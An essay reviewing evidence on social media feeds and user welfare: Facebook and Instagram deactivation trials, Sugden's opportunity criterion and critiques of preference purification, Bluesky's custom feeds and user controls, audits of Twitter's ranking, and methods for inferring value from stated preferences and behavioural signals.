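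According to PsyPost, however, the review *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no statistically significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction, and people who quit for four weeks did no better than those who quit for one.

The reviews disagree partly because they count different things. The 2026 preprint includes experiments in which people only cut down on social media, and symptoms of depression are not the same as everyday mood. The trials are also mostly small. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week, and the estimates ran from 0.02 SD, in a study of 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a study of 140. Their average margin of error was about 0.14 SD either way, more than the whole effect in the 2020 trial. Journals are also more likely to publish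 a small study if it shows an effect, which would push a pooled average up.

The 2020 trial deserves more weight than any of these reviews. It can't be among the 35 studies in the 2026 preprint, because it has several times as many participants as all of them combined. A real effect of 0.05 SD would also explain why a review of small trials might find no significant effect. The preprint estimates that a short worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms, but this assumes that results from trials lasting mostly one to three weeks, with mostly college-aged participants, apply to everyone. If the effects were as small as those in the 2020 trial, the figure would be far lower.

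### What the trials leave open

The 2020 trial was very large, but its findings on mood cover only willing volunteers who gave up one app for five more weeks while everyone around them kept it.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people Meta invited ended up in the study, and those who did were unusual. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups, such as people with less interest in politics, but they could not correct for excluding anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the platform. Those people might have missed it badly, but some might also have been the compulsive users who had most to gain from leaving.

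Expectations are also hard to rule out. It helps that the control group stayed off for a week too, but someone who has stayed off for six weeks has more reason to think it must have done her good. She also stood to earn $125 more than someone in the control group, which alone could have improved her mood a little.

Five weeks may be too short for some effects to appear. A blogger argues in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* that short trials measure people during withdrawal, when they feel frustrated, and that they feel better later. The 2026 preprint gives this some support, because longer interventions were associated with larger improvements in depression, but the review of complete abstinence found no such pattern. Over a year, a person might also lose touch with friends she knew mainly through the app, which a trial of a few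 weeks would not detect.

The most important limit is that people spent most of the freed time on other apps. The researchers tracked some participants' phones with their permission. Leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, and participants spent practically all of it on other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. If the user replaces her short-video app with another one, her mood may barely change, and the trial won't show how calling her sister instead would have affected it.

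Finally, each participant left while her friends stayed. If many people want to be on an app only because everyone else is, as Bursztyn and colleagues found among students, then leaving together could be much better than leaving alone. The nearest evidence comes from Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when it reached whole campuses at once. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin estimated that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is about 40% more than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, although the 2020 study looked at adults rather than students, and Facebook had changed a great deal by then.

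### Why the trials say little about ranking

Facebook had no news feed when it first spread through colleges, so any harm it did to students then can't have come from how it ranked posts. Quitting a modern platform doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either. Someone who deactivates Instagram loses the ranking along with her friends' photos, the adverts and the comments. If she feels better, any of these losses might be the reason. She might also feel no different because the harm from the ranking had cancelled out the pleasure of seeing her friends' posts.

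Changing the feed is likely to affect people's mood even less than leaving the platform does, so detecting the effect would take a very large sample. The estimate for Facebook in 2020 had a margin of error of about 0.03 SD either way, with 17,802 people completing the final survey. Suppose a new ranking improved mood by a tenth as much as leaving does, or 0.006 SD. Reducing the margin of error to that size would take 25 times as many people, or about 445,000 completed surveys, and the result would still be borderline. A platform with billions of users could run a study that large for a major change, but could hardly do so for every adjustment to a ranking weight.

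Facebook once used research on people's feelings to guide its ranking. *These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed* (Abril, 2019) describes how the company's researchers noticed that people felt worse about themselves after scrolling incessantly, and surveyed users about their emotional reactions. They found that people felt better the more they interacted with each other, which helped bring about the 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". But the ranking still had no measure of how users felt, so it used interaction as a proxy.

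### Feeling better and wanting to be paid

The people in these trials felt slightly better without Facebook, but they had to be paid to leave it, which is strange if leaving improved their lives. In the survey by Aral and colleagues, users wanted $101 on average to give it up for a month.

The two results conflict partly because they come from different people. The 2020 trial excluded everyone who wanted more than $25 a week to stay off Facebook, so it did not measure the mood of those who value Facebook most. But its participants also wanted money to stay off, so the difference in people does not explain the whole conflict.

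Economists who trust choices can reply that people want more from an app than a good mood. The participants in the 2018 trial knew less about the news when they were off Facebook, and some of them might have accepted a little more anxiety to stay informed. Scores on mood surveys also change little with things that nearly everyone wants. In the 2020 data, people earning $50,000 to $100,000 scored only 0.16 SD higher than people earning less, after allowing for other differences between them. If the index is taken literally, leaving Facebook would be worth more than a third of that step up in income. Few people would value it that highly, and such an economist would conclude that the index leaves out most of what they care about.

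A well-being researcher can answer that people may overrate income as well. The better evidence for this view is that people in the 2018 trial came to value Facebook less, which suggests that they had overestimated what it did for them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues infer that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus, but not that there is none.

Temptation could also explain the gap, if part of the payment compensates people for the struggle of staying away. It probably can't explain all of it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, whereas the surplus from a single platform is at least $50 billion. But they assume that the rest of people's use is worth what their choices imply, which a hedonist would dispute.

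People who quit alone report feeling slightly better on average, whereas they should report feeling worse if people demand payment to quit because being the only one left out makes life worse. Either being left out brings losses that don't affect mood, such as an invitation that never arrives, or people dread being left out more than they mind it when it happens.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking people, before they leave the app, how they expect to feel without it. A user who correctly predicts a slightly better mood and still wants $100 to leave must value something else about the app, perhaps the news or her cousin's photographs. A survey of her mood would then be a poor reason to overrule her. If she predicts a miserable month and then has a pleasant one, at least part of the price she asked for came from misjudging how she would feel.

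## The view that welfare should not be scored at all

The economist Robert Sugden objects to overruling people's choices for their own good. He argues that if you think someone's choice is bad for her, you should try to persuade her, not a regulator or a company that has made itself her guardian. *The community of advantage* (Sugden, 2019) summarises a book in which he tries to do normative economics without using the idea of preference. He thinks people may want different things at different times without making any mistake, and that a good institution gives them opportunities and lets them choose.

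### Opportunity without preferences

Sugden's basic principle, the Individual Opportunity Criterion, is that more opportunity is better for a person than less, as she sees it herself. An app that offers a documentary and a comedy gives a user more opportunity than one that offers only the comedy, whichever she would choose. Opportunity over time includes the chance to change her mind, so if she plans to watch the documentary and switches to the comedy, being able to switch is part of the opportunity the app gave her.

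Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this with choosing a pension at 30. You can want a larger pension without knowing whether, at 80, you will spend it on a world cruise, on care for dementia or on new homes for stray dogs. A financial adviser can tell you that the larger pension is in your interest without judging what matters in your life.

Sugden also rejects the idea, which Brown takes from Frankfurt, that people are most themselves when they act on desires they endorse. For Sugden, autonomy is a person's sense of being in control of her actions. On this view, a user who has never asked whether she wants to be someone who scrolls may be as autonomous as anyone else.

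### The search for a true preference

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who practise "preference purification", which means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

A user who watches documentaries in the morning and comedies at night is consistent, and a recommender can learn her pattern. The difficulty comes when she chooses twice for the same evening. Say she picks a documentary on Monday morning for Friday night, then changes it to a comedy on Monday night. Present bias can't explain the change, because Friday is days away both times. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment with the same structure, in which workers chose a free snack to arrive a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to choose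 something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier.

To purify the user's preferences, an economist has to find an error in one of Monday's choices. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made "nudges" popular, trace such errors to limits of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine an otherwise ordinary cafeteria customer without these limits, who has the intelligence of Einstein and the self-control of Gandhi. They argue that he might still choose whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Similarly, if the user knew everything about both films and could resist either, she might still be more curious in the morning and more eager to laugh at night, and she may not be able to work out by reasoning how much a laugh is worth.

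Suppose the documentary offers 8 units of interest and 2 of laughter, and the comedy offers 3 and 8. In the morning she gives interest 70% of the weight, so the documentary wins 6.2 to 4.5. At night she gives it 30%, and the comedy wins 6.5 to 3.8. The documentary is her true preference only if her true weight on interest is above about 55%, and her choices don't reveal any such weight.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a person as an inner rational agent, with complete and stable preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have no account of how this agent reasons. The slow, reflective part of the mind that some psychologists call System 2 is an obvious candidate, but there is little reason to expect it to produce complete preferences by itself if it evolved as a later addition to faster, automatic processes.

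The same problem affects surveys of well-being. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, the weight they give to each part can depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

Infante and colleagues accept that people make some mistakes. A household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity is making one, since anyone can compare the prices. They also allow that a model with two selves may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. Someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app is more like that drug user than like the cafeteria customer.

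### A defence that needs no inner agent

Bernheim, who developed the best-known choice-based criterion with Rangel, also thinks "true preferences" are a fiction. In his view, people weigh the many sides of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may vary with context. But he argues that economists can do without a true ranking if they set aside only the choices that rest on a misunderstanding.

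His example is a woman called Norma, who chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She prefers bananas to apples, and picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. She is wrong about what the box holds, but not about which fruit she prefers. Similarly, a user may open a clip because its thumbnail promises an interview with her favourite singer, and get ten minutes of adverts. To discount that click, a company only needs to know what the user thought she was opening.

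The user understood both of her choices on Monday, so Bernheim would let both stand and leave the two films unranked.

Sugden accepts the example of the boxes but disputes an experiment that Bernheim helped to run. People valued the same investment twice, once from its final payout and once from its rate of return. When those who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers trusted the one based on the payout. Sugden replies that both descriptions were accurate, and that failing to understand the mathematics doesn't show which valuation was wrong. Similarly, a user might be untroubled to hear that she spends two hours a night on an app and horrified to hear that it adds up to thirty full days a year. Both figures are correct, and neither reaction is obviously mistaken.

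*The econ within or the econ above* also defends purification without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she formed them. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but the user's attitudes would fit together equally well whether she always chose the documentary or always the comedy.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice called regularisation. For example, an economist whose model of unemployment assumes that everyone has one home must pick an address for people who have two, but doesn't claim that it is their real home. A company could similarly give interest and laughter equal weight and rank the comedy first, by 5.5 to 5. The score would be a convenient simplification, and the company would have no grounds for telling the user that her morning choice was a mistake. This seems a sensible compromise,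 and it permits much of what recommender companies already do.

### Choosing who ranks the feed

Sugden writes about markets, but his criterion fairly clearly implies that users of recommenders should be able to choose between ranking systems, say what they want in ordinary words, leave easily and take their data with them.

The social network Bluesky comes close to this. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), a paper on its design, blames the faults of other feeds on central control and secrecy rather than on algorithms as such, and proposes an open "marketplace of algorithms". Anyone can create a feed for others to use. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains that when a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to whoever runs it and gets back a ranked list of posts. She can pin several feeds and swipe between them. An early count in *Bluesky*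 (2024) found 39,639 feeds by 18,352 users, though a small minority had made many of them. According to *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), people still need outside tools to build a feed.

Leaving is easier too. Fediverse Report, a newsletter about decentralised social media, notes that people can use one account across services built on Bluesky's protocol, whereas ActivityPub requires a new account for each. Many of the students studied by Bursztyn and colleagues stayed on apps only to avoid being left out, and moving is easier for people who can keep their contacts. The protocol's openness makes this possible, but it also makes data on the protocol public by default.

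Portable accounts wouldn't fully solve the students' problem, because many of them wanted everyone to leave at once. Sugden's second criterion is that people should have as much opportunity as possible to make whatever voluntary agreements they might want. By that standard, the students lack an opportunity, since no app lets them agree to leave together.

### Whether people use the controls

The larger companies have also begun to offer controls, several of which accept requests in plain language. *No more menu diving*, in The Indian Express, explains that a user of Meta's Threads can change her feed for three days by publishing a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see. Instagram extended its topic controls to its main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that users can't ask for more posts from accounts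 they follow. Facebook began to accept written prompts in October, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Threads and Instagram still decide how long a request lasts or what it can cover, so they give users much less control than Bluesky does.

There is little good evidence on how many people use such controls. Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* predicts that most won't, which fits the Netflix engineer's experience, but it gives no figures. MySky, a Bluesky feed, has the most ambitious controls. Its users can adjust where posts come from and how much weight to give to engagement and to constructive conversation. Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, reports more than 60,000 daily users, but that figure includes people who never adjust the controls.

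*Beyond Centralization* (2026) recorded how people used their controls over 53 days. Participants changed their settings 248 times in total and told the system at least 79 times not to recommend something. They generally preferred personalised recommendations but liked being able to switch to a more varied list.

*CTRL-Rec* (2025) tested a recommender that lets people describe what they want to a language model. Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tried it with and without these plain-language requests. They rated their satisfaction 5.7 on average with requests and 4.9 without, and reported no significant extra effort. The study covered a single task, so it doesn't show whether they would still be typing requests a month later.

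People are also bad at describing the feeds they want. Someone who asks for no politics may not have considered whether she wants to hear that the council is closing her child's school. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026) used a guided interview to bring out such gaps, and participants preferred the resulting Bluesky feeds to ones based on their own descriptions. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) tested a range of controls on two groups, of seven and ten people. Participants did not necessarily find that more controls meant more work, and they cared more about whether they could check and correct what a control had done.

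These studies are promising but small, and people who join a study about controlling feeds probably want control more than most people do. Attie, Bluesky's own product for turning typed requests into feeds, is a separate app that people must seek out, according to Observer's *Bluesky’s Former CEO Jay Graber Unveils Her First Product* (2026). User control has also not been enough to keep people on Bluesky. TheWrap's *Bluesky’s Post-Election Boom Is Fading. Is Its Culture Playing a Role?* reports that Bluesky's app had 10.4 million monthly users in June 2026, 27.2% fewer than a year earlier. This decline is weak evidence against the controls themselves, because part of it followed an unusual surge after the 2024 election and critics blame hostile arguments among users.

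Much of the evidence for controls consists of satisfaction ratings and stated preferences, which Sugden's approach was meant to do without. He could use a narrower test, such as whether a user who asks for no football stops seeing it.

### Ranking without a measure of welfare

Sugden can say that a control is worth having even if hardly anyone uses it, just as the freedom to leave a job is valuable even while a person stays. But the users who never touch the control still need a feed. Fediverse Report observes that most people never change a default setting, so the default determines what they experience.

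The opportunity criterion gives little help in choosing that default. Two feeds that contain the same 10,000 posts in a different order offer the same options to someone with unlimited time, but very different options to a user who sees only the first 360. Judging which 360 give her more opportunity requires some idea of what she might want. In earlier work, Sugden and Peter Jones proposed judging a set of options by how well it serves the range of preferences that would be reasonable or normal for a person in her position. That would favour a page with a documentary and a comedy over a page with two comedies, but somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

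Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, who created MySky, accept that they can't avoid value judgments. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026), they write that "there is no value-free algorithm", and point out that newest-first order gives the most attention to whoever posts most often. They had to decide what counts as constructive conversation, even though MySky lets users choose how much weight to give it.

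Extra options can also be tempting, like the gossip clip in the model by Anwar and colleagues. Sugden doubts that many people want to restrict their own choices, though he concedes that his book was perhaps too casual about this. Many participants in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set binding limits on their phones, which suggests that he was too casual. A lock that a user can set at breakfast gives her an extra option then but takes one away at night. A principle that values both opportunities doesn't settle whether an app should offer the lock.

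*Taking psychology seriously* regards the opportunity criterion as a step in the right direction, but one that still draws too little on psychology. One difficulty is that Sugden describes autonomy as a feeling of control. Social Media Today suggests that the real value of controls like "Dear Algo" is reassurance, since people feel better having them even if they never use them. A slider connected to nothing could provide that feeling. Sugden can answer that such a slider adds no opportunity, but then someone has to check what the controls do.

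A company can do all this without claiming to know what is good for a user. But when she opens the app, the company has to show some clip first, and if she has never said what she wants, it must choose that clip on some other basis.

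## Do behavioural signals miss what users say they value?

A company can choose which posts to show a user based on what she and similar people have watched, without ever asking her what she wants. Everyone agrees that this viewing history reflects some of what she values, but they disagree about how much it misses and for which posts.

The five views of welfare lead to different expectations. If choices show what is good for people, users should mostly want the posts that an engagement ranking picks, and where they say otherwise, their answers are more suspect than their behaviour. If behaviour mixes value with temptation, answers and behaviour should differ mainly over posts with a strong immediate pull, and agree more over deliberate acts such as following an account. Someone who thinks welfare is what people endorse on reflection would also expect a gap, but wouldn't treat a quick survey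 answer as reflection. A well-being researcher would ask whether another ranking leaves people feeling better. Sugden would expect people's answers to change with the question and the occasion, just as their choices do.

### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking, conducted in February 2023 with 806 American users. Each user installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then went through all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

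| Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's ranking also raised hostility towards readers' political opponents by 0.24 SD, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because a company that tests for retention should favour posts that people enjoy. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

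Over all tweets, users slightly preferred what the ranking chose, as someone who trusts choices would predict. But that preference is tiny compared with the ranking's effect on behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that users whom Twitter had kept on a newest-first feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. For political tweets, users wanted the ranking's picks less than the newest ones. That fits the temptation view, since the ranking also added the most anger there.

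The questions may have contributed to this result. For each political tweet, users had to judge how angry its author was and whether it attacked their opponents before saying whether they wanted to see more like it, which could have made them more disapproving than usual. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit recorded each feed at a single moment.

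### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each user had judged, giving a tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and fewer partisan tweets.

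It also leaned towards views the user already held. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

Part of this tilt depended on how the researchers broke ties, which were common because each tweet could get only one of three scores. They had first broken ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users saw no more from their own side than in the other feeds. The simulation also had few tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have contained hardly any civil posts by opponents.

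Even so, the tilt weakens the hope that asking people will correct their biases. Amanda Agan and colleagues found that engagement ranking on Facebook favoured people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, a desire theorist has no reason to remove the tilt, though someone who counts knowledge as good in itself might.

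### The values that X promotes

Whether a user wants more of a tweet is a narrow judgment. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether X promotes the broader values its users say they hold. In autumn 2024 they recruited 715 American users, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. They compared each user's values, from a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and security, with the values a language model detected in posts.

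Each user's score measures how well the order of her own values matched the order in which the ranking promoted them. A score of 1 means that the orders are the same, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they are unrelated. The posts of the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. The ranking's choices among those posts scored −0.15, so X tended to promote values that mattered less to the user. The score was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, the Republicans' score was slightly positive, so the result for Democrats is more secure.

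The researchers trace the mismatch to replies. Posts that people liked and reposted matched their values, while posts that Democrats replied to had a score of −0.07. Twitter's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. If a user keeps arguing with posts she objects to, this ranking will show her more of them. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the finding by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, which was not true of likes and reposts.

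The explanation is plausible and consistent with what X later admitted about replies and ragebait. But the figures on personal engagement come from 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

A mismatch between a user's values and those in their feed is also weaker evidence than the user's direct answer about a post. A user who puts caring first may still open X for football scores and election results, and be content with a feed that contains little caring. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people want from a feed, because its participants chose the values used to rank their posts. The resulting ranking was unrelated to the one in their engagement feed.

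### Changing the feed for weeks

An audit can't show whether people would be happier with a different feed after using it for a while. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky around the 2024 presidential election, as described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks: an imitation of the engagement rankings on large platforms, a newest-first feed, or a new design that reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

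Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election. After the election, people with the new design reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

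The two articles disagree about what the new design did. According to Northwestern University, it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. According to Kellogg Insight, it involved no judgment about content and only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts. If Northwestern is right, the researchers built the fall in toxicity into the feed, and the gain in enjoyment is the more informative result. Neither article gives the size of that gain, and Bluesky's users lean left.

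The experiment also points to a simpler reason behaviour can mislead. Hardly any participants engaged with toxic or divisive posts, whichever feed they had. A small group of users produces most of those posts and most of the reactions to them. If a ranking is trained on reactions, people who react a lot have more influence over everyone's feed than people who only read.

A larger experiment found no such gain in enjoyment. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for up to six months around the same election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others received one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from reliable sources.

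Across all five, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and well-being did not detectably change. People reported slightly fewer positive experiences. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

The researchers designed these rankings to reduce polarisation, not to follow each user's stated wishes, so users had no particular reason to like them better. The rankings also faced a harder comparison. Brady's team built its own engagement feed, while Stray and colleagues tested theirs against rankings that companies had tuned for years and corrected for many things besides engagement. Their extension worked only on computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. On this evidence, making a feed more civil has little downside, but it doesn't reliably please people more.

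### Wanting to read and wanting to want to

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two recommenders that differed only in which preference they were trained to predict. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained one model to predict each answer. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. The two models picked different articles for 2,504 of them, which allowed a direct comparison.

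| | Article she "actually" wanted | Article she "ideally" wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off, out of 7 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt time was well spent, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again, out of 7 | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

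An economist who trusts choices would prefer the scandal because people clicked on it, and a hedonist would prefer it because people enjoyed it more. A philosopher who cares about endorsement would prefer the finance tips. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that the ideal recommendations made users better off, but in doing so they favour one of these views over the others.

Both models also learned from stated preferences, so users can give at least two answers about whether they want the same article, depending on how a company words the question. Asking what people "ideally" want invites them to describe the reader they would like to be. Participants said they would pay about 19% more a month for the ideal service, but they did not have to pay. A better experiment would charge them, or check a month later whether anyone had used the finance tips.

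### Asking about single posts

Large platforms already add stated preferences to their rankings. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop with people from seven of them, five of which used surveys about single items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Companies can learn things from the answers that they can't learn from likes. For example, a user who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and the company can't tell which from the like alone.

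Few users see such a question about any given post, so the company trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which would mean they account for only about 4% of the variation between answers. That is a weak basis for deciding whether one person should see one post, but such predictions can still change a feed when averaged over many posts and people. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a fifteen-day test.

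People who answer surveys may also differ from those who dismiss them. A user who is tired and absorbed late in the evening is probably less likely to stop for a survey than one who has just opened the app, but the tired user's answer would be especially useful.

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People answer differently when a company asks whether a post makes them angry than when it asks whether the post would make people angry. On five-point scales, they almost always choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

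Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can exploit this by trying out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because users' answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

### One button as an anchor

Another approach uses one clear signal to interpret all the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied it to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. They treat whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and assume that the answer is no whenever she taps "See less often". Tapping this button is their anchor variable, a behaviour whose link to value the designer claims to know.

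In its simplest form, the method works like this:

chance she valued it = 1 − (share of items with that behaviour on which people tap the button ÷ share of unvalued items on which they tap it)

Suppose that people tap the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value, and on 0.4% of all the notifications they retweet. Then 20% (0.4 / 2) of retweeted notifications were unvalued, so a retweet means an 80% chance that the user valued the notification.

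The formula assumes that retweeting affects tapping only through value, and a similar assumption is badly wrong for clicks. People often open a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. If they tap the button on 3% of the notifications they click, the formula gives a −50% chance of value. On Twitter's data, the simple version produced impossible negative results for nearly every behaviour. The researchers fixed this by letting clicking and opening affect the chance of a tap directly. The estimated chance of value was then 65% for a click, 80% for lingering more than six seconds, 93% for a reply and 95% for lingering more than twelve seconds.

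These percentages are better read as a ranking of behaviours than as literal probabilities, because the researchers assumed that users value half of the notifications Twitter's software chooses and none of those it sends at random. The method still saves a designer from setting dozens of weights by hand, and it can learn from combinations of behaviours. For instance, a long time in the app is good evidence that the user valued a notification if it brought her there, but poor evidence if she was already in the app.

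The high score for replies is hard to reconcile with what Epstein and colleagues found on X. This is probably because users don't tap "See less often" when they are enjoying an argument, even if they think little of the post, or when they can't stop watching. The button records what people reject, so the method will treat anything that tempts them without annoying them as valuable. It would also mistake Brown's user, who paused for twelve seconds because his spouse was talking, for a satisfied reader.

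Milli, Belli and Hardt decided against using the like as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They recommend checking any such measure against surveys, users' own explanations of their behaviour, and what happens when a company ranks by it. They tested only whether the behaviours came out in a sensible order.

### Return visits

A company could instead watch whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that moreish content draws a user back quickly and then loses its effect, while useful content has a weaker pull that lasts longer. In their model, the rate at which she visits is

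rate = usual rate + the sum, over past visits, of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

Here s is the time since a past visit. On average, that visit's moreish content prompts a₁ further visits and its useful content prompts a₂. The first effect fades at rate b₁ and the second at a slower rate, b₂.

Suppose one session is purely moreish and another purely useful, and each prompts 0.4 further visits on average. The moreish effect decays exponentially at a rate of 2 per day, and the useful one at 0.2 per day. Just after the session, the moreish content adds 0.8 visits a day and the useful content adds 0.08. Three days later, they add 0.002 and 0.044 visits a day. A researcher could therefore distinguish the sessions by the timing of the further visits, but not by their number.

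Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if people behave according to the model and some technical conditions hold. In their experiments, ranking by estimated usefulness served users much better than ranking by engagement, but the users were simulated and designed to follow the model.

The timing of return visits is an improvement on session length, but addicted users also return, and they may feel drawn to the app for months. The model would count that lasting pull as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addictive behaviour.

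Return visits also fail as a measure of value in other ways. The students who wished TikTok gone came back to it because their friends were there. Some of the most useful content removes the reason to return, as when someone finds a job through LinkedIn and stops looking.

### Acting for the algorithm's benefit

Behaviour can be a deliberate signal as well as a by-product of what people want. Once users know that the software tracks what they do, they can act to influence what it recommends. A user might skip a dog video she would have enjoyed because she doesn't want a week of similar videos. She might like her cousin's dull holiday photographs so that the feed keeps showing her cousin's posts.

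A user may skip a dog clip she likes because she wants fewer dogs in her feed. If the company treats the skip as dislike of that clip, it misreads her, though showing her fewer dogs may still serve her well. A defender of revealed preference can say that she chose the better of two future feeds. That is true, but the log doesn't show which of her skips were meant to change the feed. As people learn more about how a ranking works, the meaning of its signals moves further from what it was when the company first measured them.

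People also use behavioural signals to change what others see. A 2019 study by Burrell, Kahn and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that some Twitter users reported or dismissed tweets to benefit themselves or a cause. Some companies respond by limiting how much such signals count, or by giving each user a trust score. Surveys are harder to manipulate, because the company decides whom to ask.

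Ranking controls have a further weakness. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users adjust them, apart from choosing whom to follow, and an unchanged setting is little evidence of what a user wants. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta had switched it on for them. Both figures mostly reflect Meta's default rather than the share of users who prefer hidden counts.

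The few users who do respond still provide useful information. Facebook found that negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. When it used the negative reactions to predict what each person would dislike, answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

### What the extra signals cost

Companies fear losing users if they optimise for anything other than engagement, and the fear has some basis. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly newest-first feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Facebook's first "good for the world" ranking similarly reduced engagement.

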